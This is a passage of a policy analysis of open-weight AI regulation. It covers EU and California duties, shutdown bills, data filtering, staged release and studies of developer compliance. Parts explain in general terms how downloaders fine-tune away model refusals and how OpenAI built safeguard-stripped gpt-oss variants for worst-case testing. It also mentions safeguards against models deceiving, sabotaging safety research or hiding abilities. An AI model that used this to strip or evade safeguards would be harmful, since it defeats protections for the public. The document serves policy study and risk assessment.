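| Incident reporting | Works as written, but only for incidents the developer hears about | Give users and victims a way to report problems |
| Correction | Cannot be met | Publish a corrected version and ask users to switch |
| Withdrawal | Cannot be met | Delete its own download page and ask other sites to do the same |
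| Shutdown | Cannot be met | Stop the model on its own servers |

Documentation is the easiest duty to meet because it describes how the developer built and tested the original model, and releasing the weights doesn't change those facts. It becomes less useful as people modify the model. For example, a model card may report how often the original refused dangerous requests, but that figure doesn't apply to a version that someone has trained to stop refusing.

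A developer can also still report incidents on time, because the deadlines start only when it learns of them, but it will learn of fewer. It can search its own logs if a customer misuses a hosted model, but any logs from a downloaded copy belong to whoever ran it, so the developer may find out about misuse only from the victim or the press.

Duties to correct or withdraw a model are hard to meet once its weights are public, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers found an April update to GPT-4o too flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI, which runs GPT-4o on its own servers, restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people later downloaded from Hugging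 Face more than 3 million times a month.

Even if a developer could delete every copy of its model, other models trained on that model's outputs would keep what they had learned from it. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and other models in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

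### What the EU Code asks when monitoring is impossible

The Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code encourages these developers to focus on putting safeguards in place before release, documenting the model clearly, and telling downstream users about the risks. A signatory therefore has to do most of its compliance work before it publishes the weights.

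Some indirect monitoring is still possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, suggests that developers study the abuse of similar hosted models, track modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. For example, if a developer's hosted service blocks many attempts to write ransomware, the developer can guess that people are trying the same thing on downloaded copies, but it can't count those people or stop them. Tse and colleagues concede that these methods don't close the gap in monitoring.

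Developers can also embed an identifying signal, or watermark, in a model's weights or output to help investigators trace a copy or a text back to the model, though users can remove it with some effort. A developer that takes all these steps has probably monitored its model as well as anyone could. If the AI Office demanded more, it would in effect ban the open release of models with systemic risk, which the AI Act doesn't do.

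### Why users can remove safeguards

Someone who downloads a model can leave out the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Removing the refusals takes little data or computing power because refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to dangerous questions and leaves its knowledge of the subject in place. Further training can change the responses back without teaching the model any biology or chemistry.

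Researchers have tried to make refusals survive further training, and they often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. Resisting thousands of steps might not help much either, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

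Most users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one capable team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore assume that it is also releasing a version without safeguards, even if very few users could make one.

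This changes which test results matter. Suppose one model refuses 99% of dangerous requests but contains as much knowledge as a trained virologist has, while another refuses only 60% and contains little beyond what is in a school textbook. The first might be the safer product on a company's own servers, but it is clearly more dangerous as a download. Tse and colleagues would therefore set lower capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, based on what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights.

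### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI made the kind of altered versions an attacker might make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its general abilities. It then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

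The biology tests compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks and lower on the rest. It was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with web browsing.

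For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw to find hidden text. The training improved its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the more realistic simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Defenders would probably notice an intruder who tried that often on a live network, but not someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws.

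Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would at most slightly increase the biological capabilities already available in open models. If anything, their comparison overstated the difference, because they gave the extra training to gpt-oss but not to its open-weight competitors. But they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

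### Tests of newer open-weight models

When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Thinking Machines has since done something similar for Inkling, released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations, covering general misuse, vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that these versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models.

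This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's because the company published its conclusions without scores. It also describes training the altered versions to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its versions to be as skilled as possible. Still, Axios reported that the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing, so the tests came early enough to affect the decision to release them.

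Governments can also test a model before its weights are public if the developer first offers it as a hosted service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

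Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide. The assessment reports no results for a version of Kimi K3 trained specifically for hacking. The model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, so removing them would probably add little, but extra training might add more. The results are therefore best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

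### Filtering the training data

A safeguard is harder to remove if the model never learned the dangerous material. Developers can filter documents on topics such as enhancing pathogens out of the training data. An attacker then has to obtain that material and train the model on it, instead of just getting the model to output material it was already trained on.

The best-known study of this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Casper and colleagues, its filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the filtered model resisted thousands of steps of adversarial training. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answers. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so results from other groups are especially useful.

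OpenAI's results were discouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data it had not cut in the same way. The remaining biology data may have been enough for the model to do well. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field and works poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

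*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much retraining an attacker needs to restore dangerous knowledge. It compared filtering the training data with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many training tokens after filtering individual tokens as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after filtering whole documents. Larger models needed less retraining relative to the computing power used to build them, so filtering may protect the biggest models less well.

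Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and actively suppressed a subject during training, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. For a one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But if retraining a filtered model cost $50, 20 times as much would still be only $1,000. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding the right text, and nobody has established how hard that is.

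These language models are also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest of them. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Whether the findings from language models apply to biological models is still unknown.

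Filtering looks much less promising for hacking, because programmers need to know about software flaws to fix them. This is a concern because the government tests show open-weight models improving quickly at hacking.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can meet every duty in the table while a model is available only as a hosted service. It can therefore keep the weights private for a while and monitor how people use the model. Tse and colleagues describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

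Thinking Machines would add a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The company has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells such a service, but the idea is sensible because the developer can see what people try to turn the model into and can still revoke their access.

Staged release helps only if the stages last long enough and the developer is willing to stop. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for seven weekdays before releasing its weights, about a third of the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives evaluators for most risks. Moonshot had also announced the date in advance, which made it harder to delay or cancel the release after a bad result.

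### Shutdown duties in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, any "covered model controlled by a developer", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights could therefore have complied by switching off its own servers, with no duty to shut down anyone else's copies.

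The bill instead dealt with those copies before release. Developers would have had to explain how their tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. They could not have released a model if it or a modified version posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is the right approach for open-weight models, because the developer can still prevent the harm before release.

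The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has no clause on copies that other people hold. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that have at least $500 million in annual revenue from them and offer them through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".

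The bill would probably not cover a developer that only uploads weights, because the weights leave the developer's servers, unlike in a hosted service, and giving a model away rarely earns $500 million. This fits the sponsors' main concern. In August, Lieu argued for the bill by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

A company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights would find it harder to comply. Selling access would bring it under the bill, which would require it to be able to "shut down such technology" and makes no exception for downloaded copies. The Department of Homeland Security could interpret this as covering only the company's own servers. If the requirement is read literally, the company could comply only by never publishing the weights. Violating an emergency order because it could not shut down downloaded copies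 could cost the company up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days.

The department would update the bill's definitions every year and would have to consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could therefore resolve the problem either way by rule. Congress could resolve it more simply by borrowing the words "controlled by a developer" from SB 1047.

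### What hosting platforms can do

After release, the sites that distribute a model have more control over its spread than the developer does. Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope can require documentation, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, and delete models that break their rules.

Casper and colleagues report that platforms that host models struggle to identify and remove those that violate their policies. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Even at $10 a model, testing each one once would cost more than $2 million, and people upload new models constantly.

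Tse and colleagues warn that when someone modifies a model and uploads it again, the original's restrictions on use often don't carry over. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, so a platform could compare new uploads with the models it has removed. But a determined uploader can disguise a copy or use a site that doesn't check. Requiring approval for downloads can also fail, because a single approved user can pass the files on.

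Companies that run open-weight models for customers can keep logs, block abuse and switch the model off, just as the developer of a closed model can. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Few users own enough chips to run a model of that size, so most will send their requests to a company that does.

Lawmakers could therefore give monitoring and shutdown duties for the largest open-weight models to the companies that run them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a related measure, requiring open-weight models to pass safety tests to get market access. Hosting companies would be the obvious place to enforce that requirement. Neither measure would stop an attacker with enough hardware, or anyone running a small model on a laptop, but both would cover far more use than a shutdown duty that the developer can't carry out.

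### How much risk does a release add?

Developers often argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models. Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on this argument. It has merit because withholding a model weaker than several already available would give up its benefits without stopping any attacker.

The argument is less convincing when open models are compared with closed ones. A company that runs a closed model may notice that a customer has spent weeks asking for malware, and close the account. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the version that customers use. This gives a useful upper limit, but it understates the open model's added risk because it assumes that the attacker gets past every o3 safeguard without being caught.

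Existing open-weight models are a fairer comparison, but they keep improving. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Six weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, and the best open-weight score on the Chrome benchmark rose from 24% to 32%. If each release were allowed to exceed the last by eight points, five releases could raise the score from 24% to 64% without any single large increase. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem with their own method and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

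SB 1047, like current state laws, allowed only part of the marginal-risk argument. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, unless the only other source was another model the bill covered.

Marginal risk is a good basis for deciding how much testing a model needs, but there should also be a fixed limit, such as never publishing a model that, once altered, gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. This limit should apply even if a rival has already published such a model, because a second one could be cheaper to run, easier to customise or better in other languages, and so give more people the same help.

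## Are developers complying, and does it reduce risk?

Compliance has been patchy, and nobody has yet shown that the laws make AI safer. Whether a developer complies doesn't settle whether its models are safe, since it can publish every required document and still release a dangerous model. Outside researchers can check whether a document exists and how much it contains, but to find out whether it reduced risk, they would need to know what the developer would have done without the law.

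### The EU's training-data summaries

The public summary of training content is the easiest EU duty to check, because every developer of a general-purpose model has to publish one. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but they found four from smaller developers. They also found a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official template, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as the legally required summary.

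They scored all five on 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given its name and listed its data sources clearly. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
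| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. In response to the template's question about public data, it wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

At least four of the five models have public weights. This share probably overstates the difference between open and closed developers, because part of the search used an index of open-source models. The scores also measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether the answers are true.

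Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so a missing one isn't always a breach. But many of the large developers had released updated models by January. That month, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. The following August, the European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries.

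### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched every public repository on Hugging Face for references to the AI Act. In September 2026, they collected about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a model, dataset or application. Two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act. Of the roughly two million model cards, 1,012 mentioned it, or about one in 2,000.

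Of those 1,012 model cards, 955 included a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some developers said they complied, and others said users were responsible for compliance. Few explained how they had met any particular duty. One developer argued that its model wasn't general-purpose because it used less than 10^23 FLOP, mistaking the Commission's indicative figure for a rule in the Act.

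The one-in-2,000 figure doesn't measure compliance, because most uploads are probably too small, too specialised or too lightly modified to make anyone a provider, and a developer can meet its duties without naming the law. The study is better evidence that regulators can't expect the people who download models to do much of their checking for them. In more than a million discussions on the site, the researchers found 15 that alleged a violation of the Act. A single user had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of the threads.

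### Open, closed, Chinese, American and European developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions about what each had disclosed, such as how much computing power it used or whether it reports misuse. Two researchers scored every answer independently, and the companies could then respond.

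The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the method, because the researchers rewrote many questions and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored about 50 on average, and the other eight about 35. Most of the gap is due to IBM, which scored 95; without it, the open-weight average drops to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential than IBM's, averaged 30.

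The totals don't show how disclosure varies by topic. The table gives the share of questions on each topic that six of the companies answered adequately.

| Topic | Alibaba (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing used in training | 11% | 44% | 22% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
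| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 0% | 29% | 57% | 43% | 71% |

The three open developers disclosed more about how they built their models, while the three closed ones mostly disclosed more about risks. Developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, but that doesn't justify a zero for monitoring, because the questions include things any developer can set up, such as a bug bounty and a procedure for reporting misuse. IBM got full marks for monitoring with an open-weight model.

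Nationality seems to matter less. American companies scored slightly higher than the others on average, but the two Chinese companies scored much like Meta, which also publishes its weights. Mistral, the only company from an EU country, was in the bottom group and had lost 37 points in a year. One company is weak evidence about Europe, particularly as Mistral's flagship in the index was a closed model.

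Chae and colleagues also found large differences between companies among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models. Model cards from Meta and Google contained more safety-related words than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable-use policy. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety vocabulary a card contained, so developers don't seem to document more popular models better. Counting words is a crude method, however, because a card can mention biological weapons without describing any tests.

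These scores are mostly a baseline for judging the laws. The index covers models that were current in May 2025, before the EU duties began and well before California's. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but the Code was only a few weeks old when scoring began, and companies that already disclosed more were probably more willing to sign.

### Quiet changes to safety frameworks

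California requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks but lets them rewrite them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how easily a reader could notice such a rewrite. Zhu collected the available public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its changes, and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions.

A change counted as material if it altered what the developer had to do, when it had to do it, or how firmly it was committed to doing it. For example, a framework might promise tests for several risks, "including" cyberattacks, and the next version might omit cyberattacks from the list. If the developer's announcement mentioned only "clearer language on testing", a reader wouldn't learn that the developer had narrowed its promise.

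By the strict measure, developers failed to announce 64% of material changes clearly. In 30% of cases they left the change out of their accounts entirely, and in the rest they mentioned the subject without explaining what had changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers were more likely to be unclear when they weakened a commitment (70%) than when they strengthened one (52%).

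Developers varied widely in how they disclosed revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, so readers can see each changed word. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Across all the companies, Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text while keeping the same web address or version label.

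Readers can't check even Anthropic's account of how its separate compliance framework has changed. The framework lists changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts.

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually. Further AI runs tested the results, but no second person coded the changes independently. The study doesn't cover whether a change was sensible, and a company may have good reasons to drop a test that no longer works. Some of the revisions came before California's law took effect, so the 64% isn't a count of violations.

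The figures still show a weakness in California's law, which requires a developer to justify a material change but not to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which would take very little work because the developer already has both versions of the text.

### Alleged breaches

The best-known allegation under California's law concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

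OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in tests and that its internal safety advisers agreed. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

This defence has two weak points. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Second, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. A promise constrains a company very little if the company can decide what it means in the same document that announces the release. California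 could reasonably ask whether the clarification was a material change to the framework, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify separately.

California has announced no finding on the complaint. It later issued a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) doesn't name the frontier AI law as the subpoena's basis. What it means to "comply with" a framework therefore remains untested.

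In an earlier case, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, allegedly in violation of it, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had pointed out the discrepancy. At the time, a company that ignored its own policy risked mainly criticism. Since January 2026, a large developer that does the same could face a civil penalty under the law.

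### Has anyone become safer?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues said it was uncertain how well safety frameworks worked. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and there were no standard outside audits. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks usually set no numerical limit on risk, so outsiders had no set limit to measure a company against. The report also cited a study that found companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments and neglected others.

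Later evidence hasn't settled the matter, but it includes some of what a convincing case would need.

One sign of an effect would be a developer changing its plans because of a test. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until stronger security was in place. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence that California's law changed OpenAI's behavior, because OpenAI had its framework before the state required one, and the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had given it a strong reason to be careful.

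Developers might also catch problems sooner, though the summer's break-ins offer little support for this. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and Anthropic found its own cases only after reading OpenAI's announcement. Disclosure can protect people outside the disclosing company, since two of the organisations Anthropic then warned hadn't noticed anything. But the announcement that prompted Anthropic's search did not result from a legal duty.

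Safeguards added by developers are the most common kind of evidence and the hardest to interpret. For example, several companies added protections against biological misuse in 2025, before the California law took effect and before the EU could fine anyone, so the legal duties may not have been the reason.

Counting serious incidents won't soon show whether a law reduces risk. Suppose the industry averages four a year and a law halves that number. Even without the law, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents in a given year, so one quiet year would prove little. Ten incidents over five years, instead of the expected 20, would be much stronger evidence, because without the law the chance of ten or fewer would be only about 1%. But models will have changed enormously by then. Better monitoring would also uncover incidents that companies used to miss, so the official count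 could rise even if the risk had fallen.

California's first official figures are due in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general on disclosures from protected employees, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Both reports will combine and anonymise the information. The first incident report could omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI security incident of 2026, because the state decided that it didn't meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

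Regulators could learn more by asking each large developer how often a safety assessment had led it to delay or restrict a release or add a safeguard, and what it had originally planned. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, so auditors would need to compare the answers with internal records made before the test. An industry-wide total would reveal few trade secrets and would be a better measure of the law's effect than the number of documents filed.

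### Do the duties only produce paperwork?

Critics of California's law, SB 53, include Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who described its minimum requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

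Supporters see the documents as a way to find out what further rules are needed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments may entrench poor rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. On this view, California should let companies design their own safety practices, make them show their evidence, and have public bodies check it. They add that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

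A disclosure law can be worth having before anyone can prove that it prevents harm, for the reason supporters give. In the Codex dispute, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare without a published framework and a published safety report. But after ten months the complaint had produced no public ruling, and California does not require anyone outside a company to check its tests, so for now the critics are mostly right about California. Their objection applies less to the EU, where the Commission can demand access to a model, although it has yet to show that it will use that power.

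### Do they favour large firms?

In 2025, while lobbying for fewer state requirements, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later it asked California to extend the law to monitoring and security during training. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies, because newcomers would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees. He also thought the protections might be necessary.

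There is little public information about actual costs. OpenAI said that its new security for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. OpenAI did this work to secure its own systems after a break-in. California's law didn't require it, so its cost can't be used to estimate the cost of complying with the present law.

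Disclosure is probably only a modest burden. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to answer 100 questions, many of them similar to those in the EU's forms, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven companies did so, though one that declined said its team was too busy. The EU training summaries also suggest that the burden is modest, since small companies, a non-commercial project and a national research initiative published theirs before the richest developers did. Some of them had an easier task, however. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data.

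California's existing thresholds also limit the problem, because start-ups with low revenue have only the basic duties, and most don't train models large enough to have even those. The objection becomes much stronger if legislators adopt OpenAI's proposal or annual audits without a similar limit. But such a limit would let a small company with a very dangerous model avoid the expensive checks. Public testers could do some of those checks for free, which would protect competition better than exempting the company from testing.

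### Are developers keeping models out of Europe?

There is little evidence that the duties for general-purpose models have delayed releases in Europe. Meta's warning that the Code of Practice would hold back new products was a prediction, which the company made while explaining why it wouldn't sign.

The clearest documented withdrawal is of two old image models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. Their developer announced that it had retired them in a discussion that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found on Hugging Face. It wanted both to tidy up its range of models and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act. The models already had successors.

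To measure delays, researchers would need to compare the gap between US and EU release dates for models launched before August 2025 with the gap for models launched afterwards. They would also have to separate the AI Act's effect from other causes, such as privacy law, competition law or a shortage of servers. Some delays would be part of what the law is meant to achieve, such as a company postponing a launch by a month because outside evaluators need time to look for dangerous abilities.

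The Code usually sets a minimum of 20 business days for evaluators, which is a rough guide to how long such a delay might be. A developer that planned for this could run the tests while finishing the product, and one already testing for an American launch could reuse many of the results. This testing period alone would not explain delays of several months.

Developers may withdraw models more often before 2 August 2027, when the duties start to apply to older ones. A company that earns little from a model may retire it rather than reconstruct records of its training data. If the model is closed, European customers would lose access. If its weights are public, the official download would disappear but existing copies would keep working, and their users would have no developer to document the model or fix its faults.
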